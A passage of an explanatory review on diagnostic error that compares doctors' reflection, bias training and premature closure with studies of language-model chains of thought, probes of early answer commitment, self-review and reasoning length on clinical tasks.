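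If every change was one of these two kinds, in a two-to-one ratio, the average resident gained about 3 correct answers out of 80, or 4 percentage points. The real gain was probably smaller, because some changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. The residents also chose which answers to reconsider, so the result does not show what would happen if they had to reconsider all of them.

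Mamede and colleagues required all the Swiss physicians to give a first diagnosis as quickly as they could without losing accuracy, then see the same case again before giving a final one. The average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26 out of 1. In earlier studies of difficult cases, a longer and more structured form of reflection had improved accuracy by 40% or more.

The gains were larger when doctors spent more time on the second look:

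| Second look | Time per case | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| McMaster residents, free to revise or not | 17 seconds | 4% |
| Swiss physicians, required to return to the case | 108 seconds | 22% |
| Structured reflection in earlier studies | 5 to 7 minutes | 40% or more |

The studies used different cases, doctors and ways of scoring, so this is only a rough comparison. The same gain in points is also a larger percentage when the starting score is low. The 22% gain among the Swiss physicians was only about four percentage points, which is not much more than the experiment by Norman and colleagues could have missed.

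### Why structured reflection may work better than "slow down"

Structured reflection, which Mamede and her colleagues call deliberate reflection, gives the doctor a specific task. She goes through these steps:

1. Write down the most likely diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and any findings she would expect but does not see.
3. List other diagnoses that would be plausible if the first one were wrong.
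4. Make the same lists for each alternative, one diagnosis at a time.
5. Decide which diagnosis is most likely.

If the resident with the chest-pain patient had only tried to be more careful, he might have reread the tracing and the troponin result, both of which suggest a heart attack, and become more confident in that diagnosis. Listing findings that contradicted it might not have helped either, because he had not asked about the man's back. But if he had written down "aortic dissection" as an alternative and listed what he would expect to find, he would have included "sudden pain that travels to the back" and realized that he didn't know whether the man had it.

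Mamede and colleagues think the timing of the instruction matters. A doctor who has already given a diagnosis has something specific to test, and asking her to return to it prompts her to look for mistakes. A general instruction to be careful applies equally to thinking of diagnoses and checking them, so it may not prompt the same scrutiny.

In an experiment led by Jonathan Ilgen, one group of doctors gave the first diagnosis that seemed plausible, while another summarized the case and listed alternatives before choosing. The second procedure closely resembles structured reflection, but it did not improve accuracy. This may be because it came before the doctors had committed to an answer. It could also be because the procedure did not require them to check which findings supported each alternative.

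Another idea is that reflection works by confronting doctors with evidence against their diagnosis. *Think Twice* tested this by dividing the physicians at random into four groups:

| Task during the second look | First score | Final score | Time on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specific task | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 seconds |
| List supporting findings | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 seconds |
| List contradictory findings | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 seconds |
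| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 seconds |

The physicians who listed only supporting findings improved their score the most, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. They should have gained little if the benefit came from considering contradictory evidence. None of the groups had to propose alternative diagnoses, which the earlier, more successful studies required. That step may be what helps, but this experiment couldn't test it.

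The benefit of reflection also seems to depend on what the doctor knows. In one study, it helped residents only with complex cases, presumably because they could already solve the simple ones. It helped medical students only with simple cases, probably because they did not know enough to recognize a better answer in complex ones. A review of 28 studies of ways to improve diagnostic thinking found that guided reflection was the most consistently successful. But when the same research group tried it on medical students, it had no effect on accuracy (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*).

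Both sides can cite these results as support. Structured reflection is slow and deliberate, and it corrects first impressions, as Croskerry would expect. But it works by making doctors search their knowledge of particular diseases, and it fails when they lack that knowledge, as Norman would expect. I doubt the effects of deliberation and knowledge can be separated completely.

### Teaching doctors about bias

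If biases cause most diagnostic errors, doctors who learn to recognize them should make fewer errors. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which senior medical students on an emergency medicine rotation learned strategies for catching their own biases. They made as many errors on written cases as students who had not learned the strategies. In *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator*, researchers taught trainees at three levels of experience to use both intuitive and analytic thinking while examining a simulated heart. The instruction did not change the probability that trainees at any level assigned to the correct diagnosis.

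Another experiment compared the two remedies. Some participants had a checklist of questions about bias, such as whether they had considered the flaws of mental shortcuts. Others had a list of 25 possible diagnoses. Only the list of diagnoses improved accuracy. This favors Norman's position, although the list of diagnoses had an advantage because, unlike the bias checklist, it could have contained the answer.

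*10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites some evidence on the other side, a study in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on five cases. But the researchers had built those cases around common biases, and they did not assign students to the groups at random.

Many teachers still attribute errors mainly to biased thinking. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) presents a lecture for new emergency medicine residents that starts from the premise that medical errors are "largely due to errors of cognition rather than lack of knowledge." Ginsburg describes the research on bias training as mixed but favorable overall across various outcome measures. The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. Several courses taught residents to define biases, or left them feeling they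 had learned something, but didn't test whether they made fewer diagnostic errors.

The evidence against bias training as a remedy is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence about causes is less clear. Sánchez concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute similarly to diagnostic failure. The experiments can't show how much each contributes in practice, because researchers chose the cases and supplied all the information. Reviewers of real errors often blame faulty thinking, but they usually know that the diagnosis was wrong, which can bias their judgment.

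### Knowing when to think again

Even an effective method of reflection is of little use if doctors don't know when to apply it. Mamede and colleagues consider the full procedure impractical for real settings. Five to seven minutes per diagnosis is too long for every patient in a busy emergency department, so doctors would have to save it for the cases they are likely to get wrong.

Residents can identify the cases they misdiagnosed only to a limited extent. The 117 residents in the Dutch and American experiment wanted to consult other sources for 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. The McMaster residents changed only 28 of their 158 completely wrong diagnoses when they had the chance.

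Teaching doctors structured reflection in advance does not seem to solve the problem. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, residents learned the procedure by explaining it to someone else on video. Most learned it well, and 11 of the 17 videos the researchers analyzed described it perfectly. But on later cases, without a prompt to reflect, these residents were no more accurate than a control group. They also took no longer and did not mention a larger share of contradictory findings, so they probably weren't using what they had learned.

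## Is a model's chain of thought a slow, analytic system?

Telling doctors to slow down barely improved their accuracy, and structured reflection helped mainly when they already had the relevant knowledge. Language models seem to allow a better-controlled test of slow thinking, because researchers can often switch the chain of thought on or off without changing anything else. Many researchers call these settings System 2 and System 1. The comparison is partly useful, but some of what it implies about models is false, and some is unproven.

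### How the labels reached language models

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Psychologists like this puzzle because a wrong answer comes to mind at once and a little algebra corrects it.

GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, often gave the 10-cent answer too, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026). *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that models could also work through such puzzles in a way that resembled System 2. It noted that a well-developed intuition can produce a right answer without deliberate reasoning.

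The labels also suited an older idea about neural networks. As *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) explains, people often thought of System 1 as effortless association, which a neural network could perform, and of System 2 as serial and often symbolic. When language models began to solve problems in several steps, some papers credited them with System 2 abilities. After OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 appeared, the survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) assigned earlier models to System 1 and described reasoning models as closely mimicking System 2. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) interprets human deliberation, too, as a long chain of thought.

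Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, divides models differently, calling all models that write text piece by piece "System 2 machines" and keeping "System 1" for programs that sort an input into a category in one step. By that definition, even GPT-3's instant wrong answer about the ball came from System 2. Both uses are defensible, so readers can learn little about how a model works from the label alone.

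### How a model writes a chain

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on all the text so far. The same network produces the first word of the chain of thought, the objections, the "wait, let me check" and the final diagnosis. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains, but they do not add a second network to take over hard problems.

A chain of thought gives the model more computation. A network's layers run one after another, and generating each token takes one pass through them. A 60-layer network that answers at once performs 60 steps in sequence, but if it writes 500 tokens first, the sequence can be about 30,000 steps long, because each token can build on the last. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this extends the range of problems such a network can solve in principle. Garcia (2026) points out in *The Last Word Often Wins* that their proof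 does not show that the chains models actually write use this capacity.

A chain also works as a written memory, since the model can draw on its earlier sentences. But Garcia cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens, or special "pause" tokens, also gave models useful extra computation, so a model can benefit from a chain's length without relying on its content.

### What carries over from human thinking

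A chain of thought resembles System 2, which takes time and depends on working memory, in that it gives a model extra computation and a written memory. But a doctor can lose track of earlier findings, while a model's earlier text remains available, though the model may still fail to use it.

Deliberate thought tires people, which is one reason they avoid it. A model does not tire when it writes a long chain of thought, though the chain takes time and electricity. The model does roughly the same amount of calculation for "the" as for "dissection."

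A chain of thought is easy for others to read, but that does not show that the model is consciously aware of anything, as people are when they reason analytically.

The most important difference for judging a diagnosis is that the model has no separate monitor. In one common version of dual-process theory, System 1 proposes an answer and System 2 checks it. When a model writes "let me reconsider aortic dissection", it can look as if a second system is checking the first. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, argue that such text continues the same generation process and does not audit it. They are right about the mechanism, but a network can still catch its own mistakes, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

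It is also uncertain whether people have a separate analytic system that monitors their intuitions. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes evidence that people can sense a logical conflict intuitively, which suggests that the two modes compete rather than simply take turns. It adds that brain imaging has not clearly separated the two. According to Chuma and colleagues, the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber go further and hold that reasoning is itself a kind of intuition about reasons. If they are right, people are more like language models in this respect than the usual comparison implies.

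### How researchers find out when an answer forms

If a chain of thought works like deliberation, the answer should develop as the model writes. The answer might instead be fixed near the start, even though the chain continues, which is called early commitment. Researchers have two main ways to look for early commitment.

The simpler way is forced answering. Suppose a model writes ten sentences about the man with chest pain and then diagnoses a dissection. The researchers cut the chain after the first sentence, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is," and record the model's answer. They repeat this after each later sentence. If the answer is "heart attack" through the fifth sentence and "dissection" from the sixth on, the sixth sentence seems to have mattered.

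The other way is a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity. At any point in the chain, this activity is a long list of numbers, x. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability that the final answer will be "dissection" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The researchers fit the probe's weights w and constant b to many chains whose final answers they know, then test the probe on new chains. If it predicts the final answer well from the activity at the first sentence, that activity already contains information about the answer.

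Being able to predict a model's answer early does not prove that the answer is already fixed. A doctor might properly check every first impression and find that nine in ten are right. Anyone who knew her first impressions could then predict her final diagnoses with 90% accuracy, even though every check could have changed her mind. A probe that predicts a model's answer well from the first sentence of its chain of thought may likewise have found a first impression that could still change.

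### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also had a third model read each chain as it grew and name the answer the chain had reached, if any. This text monitor stands in for a careful reader.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain. The monitor could not identify the answer until much later. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the meaning of a historical term, then went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% before the chain began and never changed. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that.

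On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps, all three methods began near chance and improved together as the chain went on. The researchers measured the mismatch between the rise in the probe's accuracy and the rise in the monitor's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was smaller, 0.435 against 0.227, so some of its answers to hard questions may also have formed before they were evident in the text.

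Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probes could also decode the final answer earlier in larger models. This fits *ThinkSum* (2022), which compares large models' ability to answer immediately what smaller ones cannot with the way practice turns human deliberation into intuition. A chain of thought that helps a small model reach its answer may contribute very little to a large model's answer.

Phrases such as "wait" or "actually" are only a modest guide to what is happening inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found such turning points in 4.5% of steps in ordinary chains and 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe was confident throughout. So they are more common when the model is uncertain, but they also appear when its answer is not changing. The researchers also found that changes in the text did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction.

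### A point of no return

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which an answer settles. They tested three smaller models on mathematics, logic puzzles and the GPQA science questions, and forced an answer after every sentence. If p is the model's confidence in its forced answer, the boundary is the sentence i with the largest rise:

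rise at sentence i = p(i) − p(i − 1)

Every chain has a largest rise by definition, so the size of that rise is better evidence than its existence. In one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that answers often settle in a single step. Gemma 4, a Google model, reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its chain, compared with 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

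Before the boundary, models sometimes gave a confident answer and later dropped it. Chains in which this happened were more than twice as long as the others. This looks like real deliberation, so at least part of the chain seems to contribute to the answer.

The researchers also changed numbers in the text to see which parts mattered. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the rest of the chain, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary. However, the sentence at the boundary may often have contained the answer itself. Garcia shows that small models tend to copy an answer already written in a chain, so changing that one number could have caused many of the changed answers. The text after the boundary also mattered, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

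Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to stop a chain once the answer had settled. This shortened the typical chain by up to 55%, with little reported loss of accuracy overall. For gpt-oss-20b, the effect varied by task. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a cautious setting shortened chains by 26% and kept 98% of the original accuracy. On logic puzzles, stopping early shortened chains by only 6% but reduced accuracy from 97% to 86%. The researchers warn that stopping even a small share of chains too soon may be unacceptable in medicine.

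Unlike Boppana and colleagues, they found that the boundary depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. They may disagree partly because they left out questions that a model could answer correctly without a chain. That would remove many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers.

### Decisions before the first word

Some decisions can be read even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models would call an outside tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. Before the model had written anything, the best probes predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.90 in all four tests and above 0.95 in three (guessing scores 0.5).

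A probe might do this by picking up on features of the question rather than a decision. For example, if the prompt offers no suitable tool, anyone could guess that the model will not call one. To test whether there was a real decision, the researchers found the average difference in internal activity between "tool" and "no tool" cases and added it to the model's activity in new cases, much as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did with disease categories. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, while a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none.

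In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music, while the altered model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 and did so. The experiment shows that internal activity of this kind can control the decision, but not that the early state alone does so, because the researchers kept adding the difference while the model wrote.

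Choosing whether to use a tool is also much simpler than making a diagnosis. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small non-reasoning models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On questions about anachronisms and social behavior, probes predicted the answer before the chain began, with AUCs of at least 0.98. On logical deduction, their AUCs were only 0.69 to 0.88. The chain also helped most on logical deduction. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on those questions from 65.4% to 89.6%, but on anachronisms only from 87.4% to 87.8%.

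### Answers built step by step

Garcia's results are the clearest evidence against early commitment as a general rule. Two small Qwen models solved 200 arithmetic word problems of the kind set in primary school. Garcia stopped them after each step and asked for the answer:

| Stopped after | Qwen 2.5 3B, correct | Qwen 2.5 7B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
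| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| Step 4 | 24% | 16% |
| The whole chain | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, each model could answer only about 4% of the problems it eventually got right. The models were calculating as they wrote, and could solve almost none of these problems without the chain of thought.

The studies used different models and methods, but most of the results fit one pattern. The answer is usually readable early in the chain if the model could have answered without one, and later if it needs intermediate results. Diagnosis probably includes both kinds of case. A model may recognize a textbook heart attack as quickly as it recalls a historical term, but when a patient's findings point to several diseases, it may have to compare the diseases one at a time. None of these probe studies used a set of diagnostic cases, so we can only guess how medical cases divide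 between the two kinds.

### First answers in people and in models

Psychologists time human answers in a similar way. In the two-response method, which Thompson, Turner and Pennycook introduced in 2011, people first answer a question under time pressure or while their memory is busy with something else. They then answer it again without those limits. If System 2 mainly corrects System 1, people whose final answer is right should usually have given a wrong answer first.

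Bence Bago and Wim De Neys found that many people who gave the right answer after deliberating had already given it as their first response. Some who gave the wrong answer still seemed to sense that their answer might be wrong. Deliberation may therefore often confirm or explain an intuition, and a good reasoner may be someone with good intuitions.

A weakness of the method, as *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) points out, is that people like to be consistent and may stick to a first answer because they have given it. One solution is to add a group that only answers after deliberating. Researchers can easily do this with a model by asking for a direct answer in one session and a reasoned answer in another. Unlike the results on logical deduction, the results on anachronisms look much like those of Bago and De Neys, since the direct answers were already about as good as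 the reasoned ones.

Like people, models can stick to an answer once it is written down. Garcia gave models a correct worked solution to an arithmetic problem but changed the last line to a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5 7B followed the wrong line every time. Larger models did so less often, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so in only 1% of cases. People may stay consistent for social reasons, which probably do not explain the models' behavior, but the practical risk is similar. A model that reads its own first diagnosis may not be reassessing the case independently.

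### Does self-review correct mistakes?

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then keep checking it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this behavior in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to locate each possible answer in a chain of thought, and treated everything after the first one as review.

More than 90% of the reviews left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Review took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The McMaster residents who took a second look at their cases behaved much the same way.

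The 90% figure makes self-review look worse than it is, because a review that confirms a right answer has not failed. If a model's first answers are 80% right and review raises this to 82%, review has removed a tenth of the errors, which could be worthwhile in a hospital. But nine-tenths of the errors remain, and a reader who sees several paragraphs of checking might expect fewer. The "first answer" here also isn't an intuition, because the model had often written a long chain of thought before reaching it.

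Reviews seem to be more useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions that contained either one possible answer or six. The six-answer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and the models became hardly any better at correcting themselves. They also reviewed their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of what a doctor short of time should do.

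A program could verify the answers to all of these problems. A diagnosis is harder to check by working through it again, because the case may lack the fact that would correct it. If nobody asked the man how his pain began, a model can't find out by reviewing the case.

### Does longer reasoning improve accuracy?

The largest clinical study of this question, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. Each model was tested both ways, giving the answer alone and reasoning step by step before answering. With reasoning, 82 models did worse. Weaker models lost the most, but GPT-4o's score also fell by 3.5 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 2.1.

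Many of these tasks, such as finding drug names in a note, assigning billing codes and writing summaries, have little in common with diagnosis. Some scores also depend on closely matching the expected wording, so a model could understand a note and still lose marks. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes a chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one, so its two conditions may have differed less than they seem to. The study is good evidence that "think step by step" is a poor instruction for routine work with records, but weaker evidence about its effect on difficult diagnoses.

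Wu and colleagues also found that the loss grew with the length of the chain. Hard questions produce long chains, just as hard cases take doctors longer, so the researchers compared each model's reasoned and direct answers to the same questions. For GPT-4o, the relative loss rose from about 5% with the shortest chains to about 15% with the longest. This comparison removes much of the problem but not all of it, since the model determined the length of each chain, and a chain may become long because the reasoning has already gone wrong.

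*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's responses to clinical questions were more likely to be correct when they were under 5,000 characters. The same problem affects this finding, and it also explains how two results from Warner and colleagues can both be true. Across their medical tests, models wrote more on the questions they got wrong, yet giving a model a larger reasoning budget nearly always improved its score. The first result compares different questions, while the second compares different budgets on the same questions, so the second is better evidence of whether reasoning helps.

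Beyond some point, a longer chain of thought seems to reduce accuracy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with length, peaks and then falls. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), one model was about 54% accurate at 6,000–8,000 tokens and about 47% accurate at 12,000–16,000. The decline was similar when the researchers controlled the length themselves, so problem difficulty alone probably does not explain it. The best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest mathematics problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

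A limit on length can also make reasoning look worse than it is. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) adapted a Gemma model to medicine and tested it on MamaBench's paired cases about pregnancy and childhood illness. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, about a fifth of the model's chains ended without a usable answer.

| How the researchers obtained the diagnosis | Both cases in a pair right |
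|---|---|
| Direct answer, no chain | 53.5% |
| Chain, with unfinished answers counted as wrong | 45.2% |
| Same chains, using the last diagnosis stated in an unfinished one | 59.4% |
| Same chains, with the model told to finish | 63.6% |

The 8-point drop from the first row to the second does not show that reasoning made the model worse, because the model had often reached a diagnosis without giving it as a final answer. The researchers found a stated diagnosis in 75 of the 94 unfinished chains, and the model gave the same one in 67 of those cases when told to finish. In nearly half of the 75, it had stated its choice more than once near the end. The last row is 10 points above the first, so reasoning probably helped on these cases, although much of the text in the unfinished chains was repetition.

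Longer reasoning is therefore most likely to help when a question needs several steps and the model has room to finish, and least likely to help with recalling or copying a fact. Some clinical studies of multi-step questions are too small to test this. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), step-by-step prompting raised accuracy on questions about health records from 22.7% to 31.8%, but there were only 22 questions, so the gain was two correct answers.

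A model could also decide case by case whether to reason at length. *To Reason or Not to* (2026) tested this with two open models on four sets of biomedical questions. Each model first classified a question as needing explicit reasoning or not, and wrote a chain of thought only for those it classified as needing it. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved, and the models wrote much less. Doctors were not very good at the equivalent choice, but picking out exam questions that a model can safely answer at once may be easier than picking out patients who only look simple.

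## How can premature closure be told from a justified decision to stop?

Every diagnosis involves a decision to stop looking. A doctor who tested every patient for every possible disease would never treat anyone. *Kairos in diagnostics* points out that doctors can stop too late as well as too early. Premature closure means stopping too early. It is hard to identify because a doctor who stops too early and one who stops at the right time may do the same things.

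### Early uses of the term

In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) gave physicians, residents and students summaries of three cases and asked for a complete, precise list of each patient's problems. Premature closure was frequent and about equally common at every level of training. People who rated the lists agreed well on where it had occurred.

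Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, used a computer-based algorithm to audit the records of patients diagnosed with iron-deficiency anemia. In 24 of 35 cases, the conclusion seemed unjustified. Other physicians had accepted these conclusions without question, and the conclusions had influenced their decisions about tests and treatment. The audit did not need to establish which patients had been misdiagnosed, because an unjustified conclusion can still be correct.

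Definitions of premature closure differ on what a doctor needs before accepting a diagnosis. Teaching material from Columbia University describes it as accepting a diagnosis before it has been "fully verified." Taken literally, this would make most diagnoses premature, since doctors routinely treat patients while some doubt remains. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* instead refers to accepting a diagnosis without sufficient information. That is closer to what people usually mean, but it doesn't specify how much information is sufficient.

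### An early hypothesis is not premature closure

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which emergency physicians formed most of their hypotheses before meeting the patient or within the first five minutes. An early hypothesis gives them something to test, so forming one isn't a fault.

Premature closure happens when a clinician stops testing a diagnosis too soon. In the chest-pain example, the doctor and the resident both thought of a heart attack within seconds, but only she tested the idea.

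Testing can also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, describes a patient who left the hospital with a provisional diagnosis of inflamed blood vessels in the brain. Over later visits, the doctors gradually came to regard the diagnosis as certain and recorded it that way in the notes. They did not reconsider it even when new results contradicted it, and the patient received the wrong treatment for a long time.

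Counting a doctor's questions isn't enough to detect premature closure, because a short interview shows that she has accepted a diagnosis but not that she was wrong to accept it. In the randomized simulator trial *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, doctors who received a diagnosis in advance asked fewer questions whether that diagnosis was right or wrong.

### What reviewers found in 100 errors

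The best-known evidence that premature closure is common comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), in which Mark Graber and colleagues reviewed 100 errors involving internists. They found the cases through quality reviews, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved an injury, and 33 patients died. They studied the records, interviewed the doctors where possible, and listed whatever seemed to have contributed to each error.

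In seven cases, the reviewers found only causes for which nobody was at fault. In the other 93, they identified 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. Problems with the system, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and cognitive problems contributed to 74%. The most common cause was premature closure, which the reviewers defined as the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. They rarely blamed a lack of knowledge.

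With six factors per case, even the most common one may not have been decisive. The figure for missing knowledge may also be too low. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, note that Graber's team attributed only about 3% of the errors to it. They discuss a patient whom doctors wrongly diagnosed with sepsis because of a high white blood cell count. The count had been stable, and the patient had a bone marrow disorder. A reviewer can see that the doctors gave the count too much weight, but they may have done so because they didn't know that the disorder could look like this, in which case the underlying problem was missing knowledge.

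A larger problem is that Graber's team had no correct diagnoses for comparison. Suppose doctors stop at their first diagnosis for 800 of 1,000 patients and are wrong about 40 of them. They keep looking in the other 200 cases and are wrong about 20. Someone who reviewed only the 60 errors would see that doctors had stopped at the first diagnosis in two-thirds of them, and might conclude that stopping was the main danger. But doctors are wrong 5% of the time when they stop and 10% of the time when they keep looking.

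These numbers would not show that stopping is safe either, because doctors probably keep looking when a case is hard. A review of errors alone cannot settle the question. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of several earlier studies, including Graber's.

### The same case with a different ending

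Graber's reviewers also knew that each diagnosis was wrong. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly after learning that it turned out badly. A reviewer who knows that the patient had a torn aorta may find it hard to see how anyone could have missed it.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* They asked 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine to read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked through a case, then pick out any biases from a list. The cases were deliberately ambiguous. Half the accounts ended with an outcome that implied a correct diagnosis, and half with one that implied an error.

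The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often in the second situation. They showed effectively no agreement about which biases were present, with agreement scores ranging from 0.000 to 0.044.

A bad outcome can be a good reason for suspicion when the reviewer knows little about what the doctor did, but these physicians could see the doctor's work, which was the same whatever the outcome. Their disagreement may come partly from overlapping labels. Columbia's material defines "anchoring" as fixing on early features of a case and failing to adjust later, so one physician could call an event anchoring and another premature closure. This overlap would not explain why they reported twice as many biases when the outcome was bad.

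Voytovich's raters agreed with each other and Zwaan's physicians did not, probably because they had different tasks. Voytovich's raters compared a written list of problems with the facts of a case, whereas Zwaan's physicians had to infer what had gone wrong in someone's reasoning. People may be able to agree on whether a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, particularly if they settle on a standard beforehand, even when they can't agree on the mental process that led to it.

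Zwaan's results make Graber's ranking of causes unreliable, because reviewers who know about an error tend to find faulty thinking, and different reviewers find different faults. The results don't show that premature closure is rare or harmless.

### Causing the error by random assignment

Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by causing the errors themselves. They choose at random which doctors see a misleading clue. If those doctors make the mistake it suggests more often than the others do, the clue must have caused the extra mistakes, and the researchers don't have to guess what the doctors were thinking.

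Sílvia Mamede and colleagues ran an experiment of this type for *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). They were studying availability bias, which means overestimating how likely a diagnosis is because it comes to mind easily. Residents at a Dutch hospital first judged whether the diagnoses given for six cases were correct. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different diagnosis. These were the average scores out of 4:

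| Residents | Cases resembling an earlier one | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| First-year (18) | 2.03 | 1.42 |
| Second-year (18) | 1.55 | 2.19 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alike cases, and gave the disease they had seen earlier as their answer twice as often as they did without that exposure. The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, and the two groups combined showed no overall effect. Reflection afterward improved both groups' scores. According to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, the researchers thought that doctors with many years of practice might be even more susceptible, because they rely more on recognition. The study is weak evidence for that, since it included only 36 residents who differed by a year of training.

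Reading about a disease, like seeing a patient with it, can lead a doctor to misdiagnose later cases. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. When they diagnosed cases hours later, the entry led some of them to mistake similar-looking diseases for the one it described.

Later experiments suggest that specific knowledge matters more than years of training. In a 2020 study, Mamede and colleagues randomly assigned 62 residents to see one of two sets of diseases, then gave them all the same eight new cases. Four cases resembled diseases in the first set and four resembled diseases in the second, so each case was misleading for only some of the residents. The researchers also tested how well each resident knew the findings that distinguish similar-looking diseases.

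On average, residents in the less knowledgeable half wrongly diagnosed one of the earlier diseases in 0.97 of the four misleading cases and 0.61 of the four others. This increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The more knowledgeable half made this mistake in 0.35 of the misleading cases and 0.52 of the others, so the exposure did not seem to mislead them. The two halves had similar amounts of clinical experience and took about the same time.

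Both groups of residents spent slightly longer on the misleading cases than on the others, about 79 seconds compared with 76. A reviewer who saw only the wrong answers, and not these times, might mistakenly attribute the errors to premature closure.

In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) also assigned knowledge at random, by having 91 Brazilian residents spend two hours comparing either diseases that cause chronic diarrhea or diseases that cause jaundice. A week later, the researchers exposed them to a case that could mislead them, then tested them on similar-looking diseases. On the cases that the exposure had made misleading, residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, while the others scored 0.24. On the other cases, the two groups did not differ significantly. This is good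 evidence that missing knowledge can make a doctor vulnerable to a bias, which suggests that Graber separates knowledge gaps from biases too sharply.

### Measuring when attention drops

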